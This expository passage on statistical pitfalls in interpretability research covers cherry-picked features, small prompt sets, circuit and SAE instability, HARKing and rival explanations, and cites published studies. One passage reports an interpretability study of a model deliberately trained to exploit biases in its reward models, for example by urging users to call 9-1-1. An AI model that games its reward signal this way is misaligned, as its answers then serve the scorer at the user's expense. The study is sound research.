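Suppose that after all these precautions the sarcasm direction sorts 98 of 100 new prompts correctly. The p-value is about 4 × 10⁻²⁷, which would remain significant after any correction for multiple comparisons. But the test only shows that her direction does better than chance. If every sarcastic prompt is also hostile, a direction for hostility could score just as well, and testing more prompts of the same kind would lower the p-value without showing whether her direction represents sarcasm or hostility.

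Large samples can also make trivial effects statistically significant. With 100,000 prompts, an accuracy of 50.3% has a one-sided p-value of about 0.03 when chance is 50%. A researcher who can generate data this easily should report the effect size as well as the p-value.

The experiment on "Turkish" by Guo and colleagues shows that a feature can pass a correction and still fail to do what a researcher wants. All 39 features survived a Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, but removing the top-ranked one barely changed the model's answer. The procedure tested only whether each feature helped to predict the answer from the activations.

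Guo and colleagues also prove that, without strong assumptions about the model, such evidence can't determine the effect of pushing activations in a direction the prompts never moved them. In their data, nearly all of a typical steering change lay in such directions, but they compared it with groups of at most 11 prompts, too few to move activations in most directions.

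## Chosen examples, small prompt sets and single models

The sarcasm researcher's figure shows her three funniest steered replies, which would look good even if steering usually failed. Choosing from more replies would make this selection error worse, because the best three of 10,000 will be funnier than the best three of 100. Her accuracy score has a sampling error. It comes from 20 prompts, which would be too few for a precise estimate even if she had drawn them at random.

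### Ten striking features

Cherry-picking means showing favorable cases without saying how they were chosen. Suppose two SAEs each have 32,000 features. In the first, every feature has a clear meaning. In the second, only 1,600 (5%) do, and each of the others fires on a mix of unrelated text. A researcher who wants ten clear features for a figure can find them in either. She would have to read about 200 features in the second SAE, but her figure would look as good as one from the first.

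The figure is therefore no evidence about which kind of SAE she has, though ten features picked at random would have been very strong evidence. In the first SAE, all ten would be clear. In the second, none would be clear 60% of the time and exactly one would be clear 32% of the time, and the chance of all ten being clear would be about 1 in 10 trillion.

A researcher can still present striking examples if she also reports how she found them. For example, if she says that she read 200 random features and that the ten shown were the clear ones, readers can estimate that about 5% of features are clear, and probably between 3% and 9%.

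*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of signals that were interpretable in three language models. Attention heads move information between tokens, and these signals, which come from earlier components, determine which tokens a head attends to. A language model wrote a short description of each signal. A signal counted as interpretable if a second model accepted the description significantly more often for texts that strongly activated the signal than for random texts, after a correction for the number of signals. The share was 63% of 13,406 signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% of 15,316 in Pythia-160M and 31% of 22,223 in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. Readers would not have seen this difference if the paper had shown only ten well-chosen signals from each model.

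### When one case is enough

Critics of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that looks for circuits, object to articles that argue from one chosen example after another without counting the cases that failed, though they accept that examples help readers build intuition. They also worry that researchers who judge methods by their best examples will tend to improve the best case rather than the average one. Some extend the complaint to the choice of task. If researchers don't explain why they studied one simple behavior rather than another, readers can't tell how many others they tried first.

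The usual defense of chosen examples is that some claims need only one case. Just as one black swan proves that black swans exist, however the observer found it, one prompt on which a model plans ahead proves that the model can plan ahead.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, make this argument about their own work at Anthropic. They studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku by building a more interpretable replacement for parts of it. For each prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, which shows how the replacement's features influence each other and the answer. One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggests that the model first represents Texas and then combines it with "capital" to get Austin. To test this in the original model, they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features,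 and the model answered Sacramento.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" calls its examples "existence proofs" and describes them as success cases. The researchers estimate that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the figure is hard to make precise. They also describe the published cases as a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect. In about half of the poems they examined, they found signs that the model chooses a rhyming word before it writes the line. For the other half, they can't tell whether the model didn't plan ahead or whether the replacement model, the more interpretable substitute they analyzed, lacked features for the planned words.

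Without this disclosure, a reader might assume that the method works on most prompts. But "about a quarter" is a rough figure. It depends on which prompts the researchers tried and what they found satisfying, so it doesn't predict how often the method would work on somebody else's prompts.

A single example can prove that a mechanism exists only if the example itself is sound. Someone who searches thousands of prompts for signs of planning will find a few that look right by chance, and these aren't evidence of planning. Lindsey and colleagues reduced this risk by trying to run validation experiments only after choosing a case, and by fixing the feature labels before measuring the effects. The swap to Sacramento was a new test that could have failed, so choosing the prompt for its tidy graph doesn't explain the result.

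### Sixteen out of twenty

Suppose the sarcasm researcher steers the model on 20 prompts that were not chosen to favor the result, and 16 of the replies are sarcastic. The success rate is 80%, but another 20 prompts might give 13 or 18 sarcastic replies. A confidence interval shows how far off the 80% could plausibly be by giving the range of true rates that would not make 16 out of 20 surprising.

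For an observed rate of 16 out of 20 independent prompts, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate runs from about 58% to 92%. The interval contains each rate r for which the observed rate, here 80%, lies within 1.96 standard errors of r. The standard error for n prompts is √(r(1 − r)/n), which is about how far the observed rate typically falls from the true rate. With 20 prompts, it is 11 percentage points at a true rate of 58.4% and 6.1 points at 91.9%, so 80% is just inside the limit in both cases.

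So the researcher can be fairly confident that steering works more often than not, but she can't tell whether its success rate is 60% or 90%. Small prompt sets are even weaker for comparisons. A rival direction that succeeds on 13 of 20 prompts has an interval of 43% to 82%, which overlaps most of hers. With 160 successes out of 200, her interval would narrow to between 74% and 85%.

### Twenty prompts from one template

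The calculation assumes independent prompts, but researchers often generate prompts by filling in the blanks of a template. "Great, another meeting", "Great, another form" and "Great, another Monday" all come from one template. If the direction responds just to the phrase "Great, another", it will succeed on all three prompts and would succeed on a hundred more, but the researcher will have learned only about that phrase.

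A formula from survey statistics estimates the loss. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template, which is 0 if sharing a template makes no difference and 1 if all its prompts succeed or fail together. With m prompts from each template and n prompts in total, the set is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent prompts, if the aim is to estimate the success rate across all templates.

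| Prompt set | Worth if ρ = 0.2 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 templates, 1 prompt each | 20 | 20 |
| 5 templates, 4 prompts each | 12.5 | 8 |
| 1 template, 20 prompts | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| 1 template, 200 prompts | 4.9 | 2.0 |

Adding 180 prompts from the same template barely helps, because the effective sample size can't exceed 1/ρ however many prompts the researcher generates, where ρ is the correlation between results on prompts from the same template. If ρ is 0.2, her interval of 58% to 92% should widen to about 34% to 97%. She can't estimate ρ from one template, because that requires comparing results across templates.

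### Clark's fallacy

Psychologists made the same mistake with words. Suppose 50 people read 20 nouns and 20 verbs, and they read the nouns faster. A test that counts only the variation between people shows that another 50 people would probably also read these nouns faster than these verbs, but not that people read nouns in general faster, because a few unusually easy nouns could produce the whole difference. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, because it treats the words in the study as a fixed effect, meaning as the only words of interest. To draw conclusions about a language, researchers have to treat the words as a sample from it and use a test that also counts the variation between words.

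In interpretability, repeated replies from a model can have the same role as the 50 people. Language models generate each token partly at random, so a researcher can draw 100 replies to each of her 20 prompts and report 2,000 results. Those results give a precise estimate of how the model responds to the 20 prompts, but a claim about prompts in general still rests on a sample of 20.

Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in the systems that score its answers, including a bias toward advice to call the emergency services. They asked it for the top law schools and sampled 50 continuations of its answer, of which 21 (42%) told the user to call 9-1-1. When they suppressed features related to the biases, the number fell to 3 (6%). The drop is far larger than chance would explain, but all 50 continuations answered the same question. Suppressing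 the features also reduced biased behavior in the paper's two other examples, a poem and a soup recipe. The evidence that these features drive such behavior in general therefore comes from three prompts.

They tested a different claim on 100 short questions or statements. One of the features fired on all 100 when they were formatted as a chat, and on only 1 without the formatting. If the 100 are a fair sample of such prompts, the true rate with chat formatting is probably at least 96%. The prompts' shared format is not a problem here because it is what the test is about.

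### Steering vectors across prompts

Averages can hide variation between prompts. Suppose the researcher's direction, used as a steering vector, raises the sarcasm of replies by an average of 1 point on a 10-point scale across 20 prompts (these numbers are invented). It might add 1 point on every prompt, or it might add 4 points on 8 prompts and subtract 1 point on the other 12, in which case it lowers sarcasm more often than it raises it. She already has the data to plot all 20 changes, which would distinguish the two cases.

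The effect of steering can depend on the token position as well as on the sentences used to compute the vector. In the poem experiment, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for the planned rhymes and activated one for "green" at different tokens. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break before the second line. Someone who had steered at any other token would have concluded that the features had no effect on the final word.

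### A known circuit on altered prompts

The best-studied circuit in a language model is probably the one for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues described the circuit as finding the names in the sentence, removing any that appear twice, and outputting the one left over.

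Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this account on prompts where it should fail. In one version they added "Mary was happy" after the first clause, so that both names appeared twice, and in another they added a third mention of Mary. They generated 200 prompts of each kind. To measure how strongly the whole model and the circuit alone preferred the right name, they subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's.

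| Prompts | Whole model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary appears twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary appears three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

On the original prompts, the circuit looks like a good but slightly weak copy of the model. On the altered prompts, it does better than the model it is supposed to explain. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits, which is to run the circuit alone by replacing the activity on every path outside it with an average. In this circuit, the second "John" is the only name whose path to the duplicate-detecting heads survives, so the circuit always suppresses John, whatever the rest of the sentence contains. The full model, with all its paths intact, splits its attention between the names. The original prompts didn't reveal this because John was the only repeated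 name in them.

Searches for new circuits on the altered prompts found all of the original components again, with 92% of the connections overlapping in one case and 85% in the other. The paper concludes that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. That is fair for which components take part, but less so for the three-step account of what the circuit does. That account predicts that the model should fail on these prompts, but with two mentions of Mary the model still prefers the right name about 89% of the time.

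Franco and colleagues studied the same task prompt by prompt and found that different formats produce distinct clusters of circuits. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit depends heavily on the order of the names, while in Pythia-160M it depends more on small changes of wording. Someone who tested only name order would therefore get an accurate result for GPT-2 Small but a misleading one for Pythia-160M. They also ran the task in four languages and found that the model reused many of the same components, but the signals between them often differed.

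### How much a circuit changes

Nainani and colleagues changed the prompts on purpose, but a researcher who keeps to one kind of prompt may also get a different circuit each time she repeats her search. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) found this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They tested automated methods that score each connection, or edge, between a model's components by its effect on the answer, average the scores over a set of prompts, and keep the highest-scoring edges. They tested GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks, which were indirect object identification, making a verb agree with its subject, and naming a year later than the one in the prompt.

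They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one. Identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no shared edges score 0. They also recorded the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the whole model's. Then they varied the prompts in three ways.

| What changed | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error | Edges shared by two 100-edge circuits at that overlap |
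|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the original set, 100 times | 0.561 | 0.440 | 72 |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 0.300 | 88 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 | 89 |

The resampling method, the bootstrap, draws a new set of prompts from the original set with replacement, so each new set repeats some prompts and omits about a third of the originals. This imitates the random variation in a limited sample. Resampling changed the circuits more than new prompts did, which is odd because a new set also varies by chance. Méloux and colleagues interpret the result to mean that sampling noise changes individual edges, while the general mechanism is more robust to rewording. The repeated and missing prompts in the resampled sets may also contribute to the difference.

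Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each edge on each prompt in GPT-2 Small, and found that it typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. With a widely used fast approximation, the variation was much greater, often exceeding the average itself. Because these scores are so noisy, changing a few prompts can move an edge above or below the ranking cut-off. Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 Small.

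Changing the method's settings had the largest effect. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only 3, an overlap of 0.086. Their circuit errors were almost equal, at 0.20 and 0.19, so a researcher who checked only the error would have had no reason to prefer one. On indirect object identification, the overlap fell as low as 0.071, with circuits of 9 and 6 edges sharing only one. But every circuit for that task gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of the prompts, so these look like poor circuits, and their disagreement is better evidence about the methods than about the model.

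Méloux and colleagues suggest resampling the prompts at least 100 times and treating a circuit as stable only if the mean overlap exceeds 0.8. They call this threshold tentative, and the average circuit in their resampling tests would not meet it. Their results cover one family of methods and three simple tasks. Their overlap measure also counts all edges equally, so a circuit that kept the same few important edges each time could still score as unstable if its minor edges changed.

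### SAE features across random seeds

Training an SAE begins from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. If the features SAEs find are really in the model, two SAEs that differ only in their seed should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that they often don't. In an SAE with about 131,000 features, trained on one feedforward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They saw this effect in three language models and several kinds of SAE. A popular newer kind, which fixes how many features may be active at once, was less stable than an older kind even at the same sparsity. They conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break up a model's activations, but that its dictionary should not be read as a list of the features the model uses.

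The other 70% aren't necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each feature would have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. Features with a high probability carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict text. Unstable features had weak effects individually, and were mostly rare features that respond to the surface form of the text. But groups of unstable features could reflect a structure that reappeared across SAEs. For example, two related concepts might together occupy a plane in the activations. One SAE might describe the plane with arrows pointing north and east, and another with arrows pointing northeast and southeast. Both have found the same plane, although none of their arrows match.

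If the sarcasm researcher's feature doesn't reappear in a second SAE, the model may still represent sarcasm in a plane that the second SAE has divided differently. She would then have evidence for the plane but not for her direction in it. Training a second SAE takes little compute for a small model, so it is worth doing before she names the feature in a paper's title.

### One model, one checkpoint

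Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) say in their position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that most circuit analysis studies a single model, often at a single checkpoint (a copy saved at one moment in training). Researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small usually don't know whether GPT-2 Medium has it, or whether GPT-2 Small would have it again if retrained with another seed. Biderman and colleagues don't count how often this happens, though they give an example of what a single checkpoint can hide. Neurons that respond to only one class of input once looked like promising targets for interpretation, but later work showed that they can harm a network's performance and are left over from early training.

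Some studies did check more widely. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through training in models of several sizes. The overall algorithm often stayed the same while the components implementing it changed, sometimes late in training. Circuits in larger models needed more components. Tigges and colleagues conclude that a circuit found in a small, fully trained model can inform work on larger ones.

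In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguished five ways in which two models could share a mechanism. Their components could match in function, position in the network, when they form during training, relations to other components, or the region of the weights they occupy. A claim that two models have "the same circuit" is vague unless researchers specify which kind of match they mean.

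Trott then tested the position and timing of previous-token heads, a simple kind of attention head that attends to the token immediately before. He used four sizes of the Pythia language model, with nine seeds per size, and examined 16 checkpoints from each run. In all four sizes, the heads tended to form after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Their location varied much more. In the smallest size, the strongest head formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others. The finding that Pythia models develop these heads early in training therefore generalizes, but a finding that the head is in layer 3 may not hold when the same model is trained again with a different seed. Trott defined the heads by where they attend and didn't test what the models use them for.

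These studies are reasonably consistent with the circuit-overlap results. Broad descriptions, such as the kind of head a model contains or the steps of an algorithm, tend to hold across seeds and model sizes better than lists of edges and layer numbers. But Biderman and colleagues warn that in a variety of settings even the broad mechanism differs between models that perform similarly.

### What each sample supports

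A sample of models has the same weaknesses as a sample of prompts. If all nine seeds of one model show a mechanism, the 95% interval for the share of seeds that would show it runs from 70% to 100%. But the nine runs share an architecture and training data, as prompts from one template share a phrase, so they are weak evidence about a model built differently. The table applies these points to the sarcasm study, assuming that the researcher didn't choose the prompts or models for their results.

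| What she tested | What she can claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, where an intervention changed the reply as she predicted | The mechanism operates on this prompt | How often it operates on others |
| Many prompts from one template | It operates on this template, at a rate she can give with an interval | Other wordings |
| Many templates | This model uses it for sarcasm of the kinds she sampled | Other models, including this one retrained |
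| Several seeds of one model | This architecture and training data tend to produce it | Other sizes, architectures and data |
| Several sizes, architectures and datasets | It is common in the family of models that these represent | Models unlike them |

Not everyone needs the last row. A company that wants to know whether its own model hides its reasoning can study that model alone, although it needs a wide range of prompts. Trott argues that most interpretability research aims to find mechanisms that many models share. For that aim, even the last row is hard to reach, because the available models exist for commercial reasons or to suit particular projects, and nobody chose them to represent all possible models.

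## Explanations made after the result and their untested rivals

A large and varied sample can show that a result is general, but not why it occurs. Researchers usually come up with the explanation after seeing the results. If they stop there, they may have a just-so story, a plausible account made to fit the known facts and not tested on any others. The name comes from Rudyard Kipling's children's tales, in one of which the camel gets its hump as a punishment for laziness. The paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould used it in the 1970s to criticize biologists who explained animals' traits similarly.

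In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr gave the name HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", to the related habit of presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first. Suppose the sarcasm researcher steers her model on prompts about work, family and food, and only the replies about work become sarcastic. She concludes that the model learned sarcasm from people complaining about their jobs, which is a reasonable idea. She is HARKing if she writes, "We predicted that steering would work best on prompts about work."

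Readers would then think the result had tested a prediction that could have failed. But if only the replies about food had changed, she would have claimed to have predicted that the model learned sarcasm from restaurant reviews. The idea may still be true, but the data that suggested it can't also test it. She may not know she is misleading anyone, since people misremember their own earlier theories, as Kuhn's participants did.

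### The missing premise

Honest reporting removes the HARKing but not the just-so story. The researcher's argument has three steps:

1. She inspects a network and proposes a mechanism for some behavior.
2. The mechanism fits her observations.
3. Therefore, it is the mechanism the network uses.

Step 3 doesn't follow from the other two without the further premise that no other plausible mechanism fits the observations as well. A researcher who has evidence for that premise has a good argument, regardless of when she thought of her mechanism. Without that evidence, she knows only that her mechanism is one of those that fit.

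Interventions don't always rule out rival explanations. Suppose a model has two pathways for detecting sarcasm, either of which is enough on its own. One relies on exaggerated wording, the other on a clash between the remark and the situation. One researcher finds the wording pathway, disables everything else, and sees that the model still detects sarcasm. Another does the same with the clash pathway. Both have causal evidence for the pathway they found, but either would be wrong to claim it is the only mechanism.

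*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this situation, called overdetermination, as a main reason causal methods give conflicting answers, and recommends a wider range of interventions. Here, either researcher could disable only her own pathway. The model would still detect sarcasm, so she would learn that another route exists.

### The Donkey Kong transistors

Researchers seldom know the true mechanism, so they can't easily check how often an explanation that fits the data is wrong. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this problem in their 2017 paper *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by studying a computer chip that engineers already understood completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor, treated three video games as its "behaviors", and analyzed it with standard neuroscience methods.

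Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors of a simulated microprocessor one at a time while it ran video games. Some transistors were essential for only one game, such as *Donkey Kong*. These transistors carry out simple operations, such as steps in adding two numbers, that the other games happened not to depend on in the same way. A neuroscientist who found the same pattern in a brain might conclude that the parts involved were specialized for *Donkey Kong*.

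Both explanations predict the results for the three games, so repeating the experiment on those games wouldn't distinguish them. Testing a new program that is unrelated to *Donkey Kong* but needs the same operations would. Engineers designed the chip, whereas training produces a neural network, so a method that fails on the chip may still work on a network. But the study shows that an analyst can have a complete record of a system's activity, intervene precisely, and still reach the wrong explanation.

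### 45,543 readings of one network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could, in principle, determine its value. By analogy, an explanation is non-identifiable if other, incompatible explanations meet the same standard of evidence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) measured how common this is in networks small enough to search exhaustively.

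Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can do this in several ways. It could compute whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then output 1 if at least one is but not both. Or it could check for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and output 1 if either holds. These algorithms have different intermediate steps, so someone who looks inside the network should be able to tell them apart.

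Méloux and colleagues tried the two usual strategies, one of which is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. They tested every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they looked for logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activations of its neurons. They found 45,543 consistent interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. The researchers took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons whose activations could represent the intermediate steps. To test each match, they patched in those neurons' activations from another run and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm, so even this demanding causal test did not show which algorithm the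 network used.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first strategy. Choosing the simplest explanation did not resolve this ambiguity.

These totals count the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two explanations. That is fair if the claim is about where the computation happens, but it overstates the problem if the claim is only about which algorithm the network uses. However, the search skipped the larger circuits, so the circuit-first totals are too low.

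It is unclear whether the problem extends to large models. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. In small networks, however, the number of explanations fell as training tasks were added, up to about four tasks. A language model uses its components for many tasks, so it may also have fewer alternative explanations. Nobody can check this by listing every circuit in a large model. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale should show why.

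### One network, two algorithms

Separate research teams can also propose rival explanations, as happened with networks that learned to combine permutations. A permutation is a way of rearranging objects, and five objects have 120 of them. Doing one permutation after another always gives a permutation of the same objects. With this rule for combining them, the 120 permutations form a mathematical group called S₅. The network receives two permutations and must output the result of combining them.

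The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden neuron adds a number that depends on the left permutation to a number that depends on the right one, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The question is how these numbers produce the right answer.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explained the network through representation theory. A representation assigns each permutation a matrix (a grid of numbers), so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining their permutations. In their account, the network converts the two permutations to matrices, multiplies them, and combines the product with the matrix that undoes each candidate answer. For the correct answer, the two cancel out, which gives it the highest score.

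Their evidence included one S₅ network in which just two representations explained over 99.9% of the variation in the input and output weights and about 90% of the variation in the hidden neurons, but only 59% of the variation in the output scores.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. Their account uses cosets, which here are sets of permutations that share a property, such as moving the object in place 5 to place 1. They noticed that almost every neuron took only a few distinct values and that these values matched cosets.

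In one of their examples, a neuron tracks the object that starts in place 5. The right permutation acts first, and the neuron's right-hand number is the place where that permutation sends the object. The left-hand number is the place that the left permutation moves into place 1.

| Place | Number if the right permutation sends the object here | Number if the left permutation moves this place into place 1 |
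|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

If the right permutation sends the object to place 4 and the left one moves place 4 into place 1, the numbers are 2 and −2. They cancel, and the object ends in place 1. If the left permutation instead moves place 2 into place 1, the sum is 4 and the neuron fires, which means the object is not in place 1. Another neuron with the signs reversed fires on negative sums. Together, neurons for all 25 combinations of starting and final places can rule out every wrong answer.

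One team described matrix multiplication, and the other described a process of elimination. Stander and colleagues had copied the earlier setup exactly and knew of the conflict. They concluded that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

### What both accounts left out

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams were right about individual neurons. Each neuron's numbers came from a single representation and were roughly constant on cosets. But neither team had fully explained how the neurons worked together. Chughtai and colleagues had not said how the hidden neurons multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues had not ruled out many other sets of numbers that would cancel in the right places but give wrong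 answers elsewhere.

The missing part is easiest to picture with four objects placed at the four corners of a tetrahedron. Each permutation of the objects then corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the tetrahedron. The matrices for these movements form a representation, as in the account by Chughtai and colleagues. Each movement also sends a given corner to one of only four positions, so a neuron whose output depends on where one corner goes takes only a few values, as Stander and colleagues observed. Wu and colleagues found this tetrahedron in the weights of networks trained on four objects. For five objects, the corresponding shape has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and each neuron is associated with a pair of points.

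An account that explains both earlier ones could itself be a just-so story. Wu and colleagues therefore tested whether it could guarantee the network's accuracy without running every input. Their program builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly and calculates how far its score for the right answer exceeds its other scores. It then calculates the most the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the lead is bigger than the possible difference, the real network must be right. A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program checks the ideal network against the real weights.

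They ran the test on 100 networks trained on S₅, all of which were in fact completely accurate.

| Basis for the guarantee | Average accuracy guaranteed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Running every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets alone | 0% | Not given |
| The combined account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The 50.4% is an average. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks departed from their account in specific ways, such as lacking neurons for some pairs of points. They claim to understand only about half of the networks.

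All 100 networks showed both of the patterns the earlier teams had reported, including the networks that the combined account doesn't explain. The patterns therefore can't be used to identify a network's algorithm. The causal experiments by Stander and colleagues had a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that could not be using the coset algorithm and got results in the same direction as the originals.

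A guarantee of 0% is weaker evidence against the coset account than it looks, because Wu and colleagues had to translate the account into a program themselves, and they say some of their cautious assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence for an account. Such a proof is possible because the task has a complete mathematical description, which researchers don't have for sarcasm.

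### Hypotheses that can fail

The group-operations teams at least made claims that someone could check. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that many interpretability claims are too vague to check. They want researchers to state falsifiable hypotheses, meaning ones that some possible result would count against. They show how to strengthen a hypothesis about selective neurons, which respond mainly to one feature, such as curves.

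| Strength | Hypothesis | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how the network works | No result would clearly contradict it |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, the network should contain selective neurons | They could exist without being important |
| Average | If selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, removing selective neurons should lower accuracy | It names no rival |
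| Strong | Removing curve neurons should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity. If the network relies more on directions spread over many neurons, removing a curve direction should lower it further | |

In 2017, researchers found a neuron in a language model that tracked the sentiment of a text, and the discovery attracted a lot of interest. According to Leavitt and Morcos, others later removed this "sentiment neuron" and found that the network could detect sentiment almost as well without it.

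Removing a neuron is also an incomplete test, because the rest of the network learned to work with the neuron in place. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained image classifiers with a penalty that discouraged neurons from specializing in particular classes of image. These networks performed about as well as those trained without the penalty, and sometimes better, which is consistent with the finding that specialized neurons are left over from early training.

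Six years later, Lin and Liu looked for tests of this kind in ten well-known interpretability papers. They focused on identification assumptions, the conditions under which the evidence would single out one cause. Activation patching, for example, relies on the assumption that the patch doesn't switch on a parallel pathway that the model would normally leave idle. None of the papers had a section setting out its assumptions, although six discussed them in part. None had a test that could have shown a core assumption to be false, although three had a weaker check of how sensitive the results were.

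The ten papers reported plenty of evidence, but Lin and Liu found that researchers in five of them treated a good score, such as a high match between circuit and model, as support for a causal claim without saying why the score would point to that cause rather than another. The only two papers that clearly distinguished a good score from support for a causal claim were critiques of interpretability methods.

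Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person classified them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. They then extended the audit to 30 papers and again found no dedicated section. This adds little, because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as publication year, which would rarely show whether the main text had such a section. The coders also agreed only 57% of the time on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions. The result from the ten papers is therefore more informative, and Lin and Liu describe it as evidence of a gap rather than an estimate of its size.

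They propose that any paper making a causal claim include a section that lists its assumptions, tests at least one, and explains what would change if the assumptions failed. They acknowledge that researchers might fill in the section as a formality.

### Do explanations have to be unique?

One reply to these criticisms is that statistical tests can catch bad explanations. Claudia Shi and colleagues developed such tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024). They reasoned that a good circuit should preserve the model's behavior, that the behavior should depend on the circuit rather than the rest of the model, and that the circuit should contain no unnecessary parts. They tested six published circuits. The circuits that developers had built into models by hand fitted these criteria well, while those that researchers had discovered in trained models fitted them to varying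 degrees.

Tests like these give researchers a common standard and can rule out bad circuits. But they evaluate one circuit at a time, so a rival circuit might pass too. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, many incompatible circuits can remain even after researchers select for a close match to the model's behavior and the fewest parts.

Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues give this example and accept that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. They also describe a recent dispute about a method that finds and edits a direction in a network's activations. Critics showed that the edit could work by activating a dormant pathway,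 which would misrepresent how the network normally works. Defenders answered that the method was meant to predict and change the network's behavior, and could still do so.

This is a good defense if the researcher claims only what her purpose requires. The two formulations of mechanics agree on every prediction, but two explanations of a network may agree only on the inputs researchers have tried. Someone who wants to stop a model from being sarcastic needs to know whether a second pathway also produces the sarcasm, because disabling only the first would then leave the behavior intact. If the evidence fits several explanations, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one arbitrarily.

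A final reply is that explanations made after the result are a source of hypotheses. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition an essential first step, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements. Research on group operations supports this view. Stander and colleagues found the coset pattern by examining activations until they saw it in a histogram. Wu and colleagues guessed one of their key relations by analogy with a network that performed modular addition, then checked it against the weights. A rule against forming explanations after seeing the data would have prevented both discoveries.

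### Testing a named rival

A researcher can keep an explanation she came up with after seeing the result and still test it. She names the most plausible rival, finds an input or intervention for which the two explanations predict different results, and runs that test.

Suppose the sarcasm researcher has an SAE feature that fires on "Great, another meeting." She thinks it represents sarcasm. A colleague thinks it represents praise followed by something unwelcome, whether or not the speaker is being sarcastic.

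| Remark | If the feature represents sarcasm | If it represents praise followed by bad news |
|---|---|---|
| "Great, another meeting." | Fires | Fires |
| "Take your time, I've got all day." (said sarcastically) | Fires | Silent |
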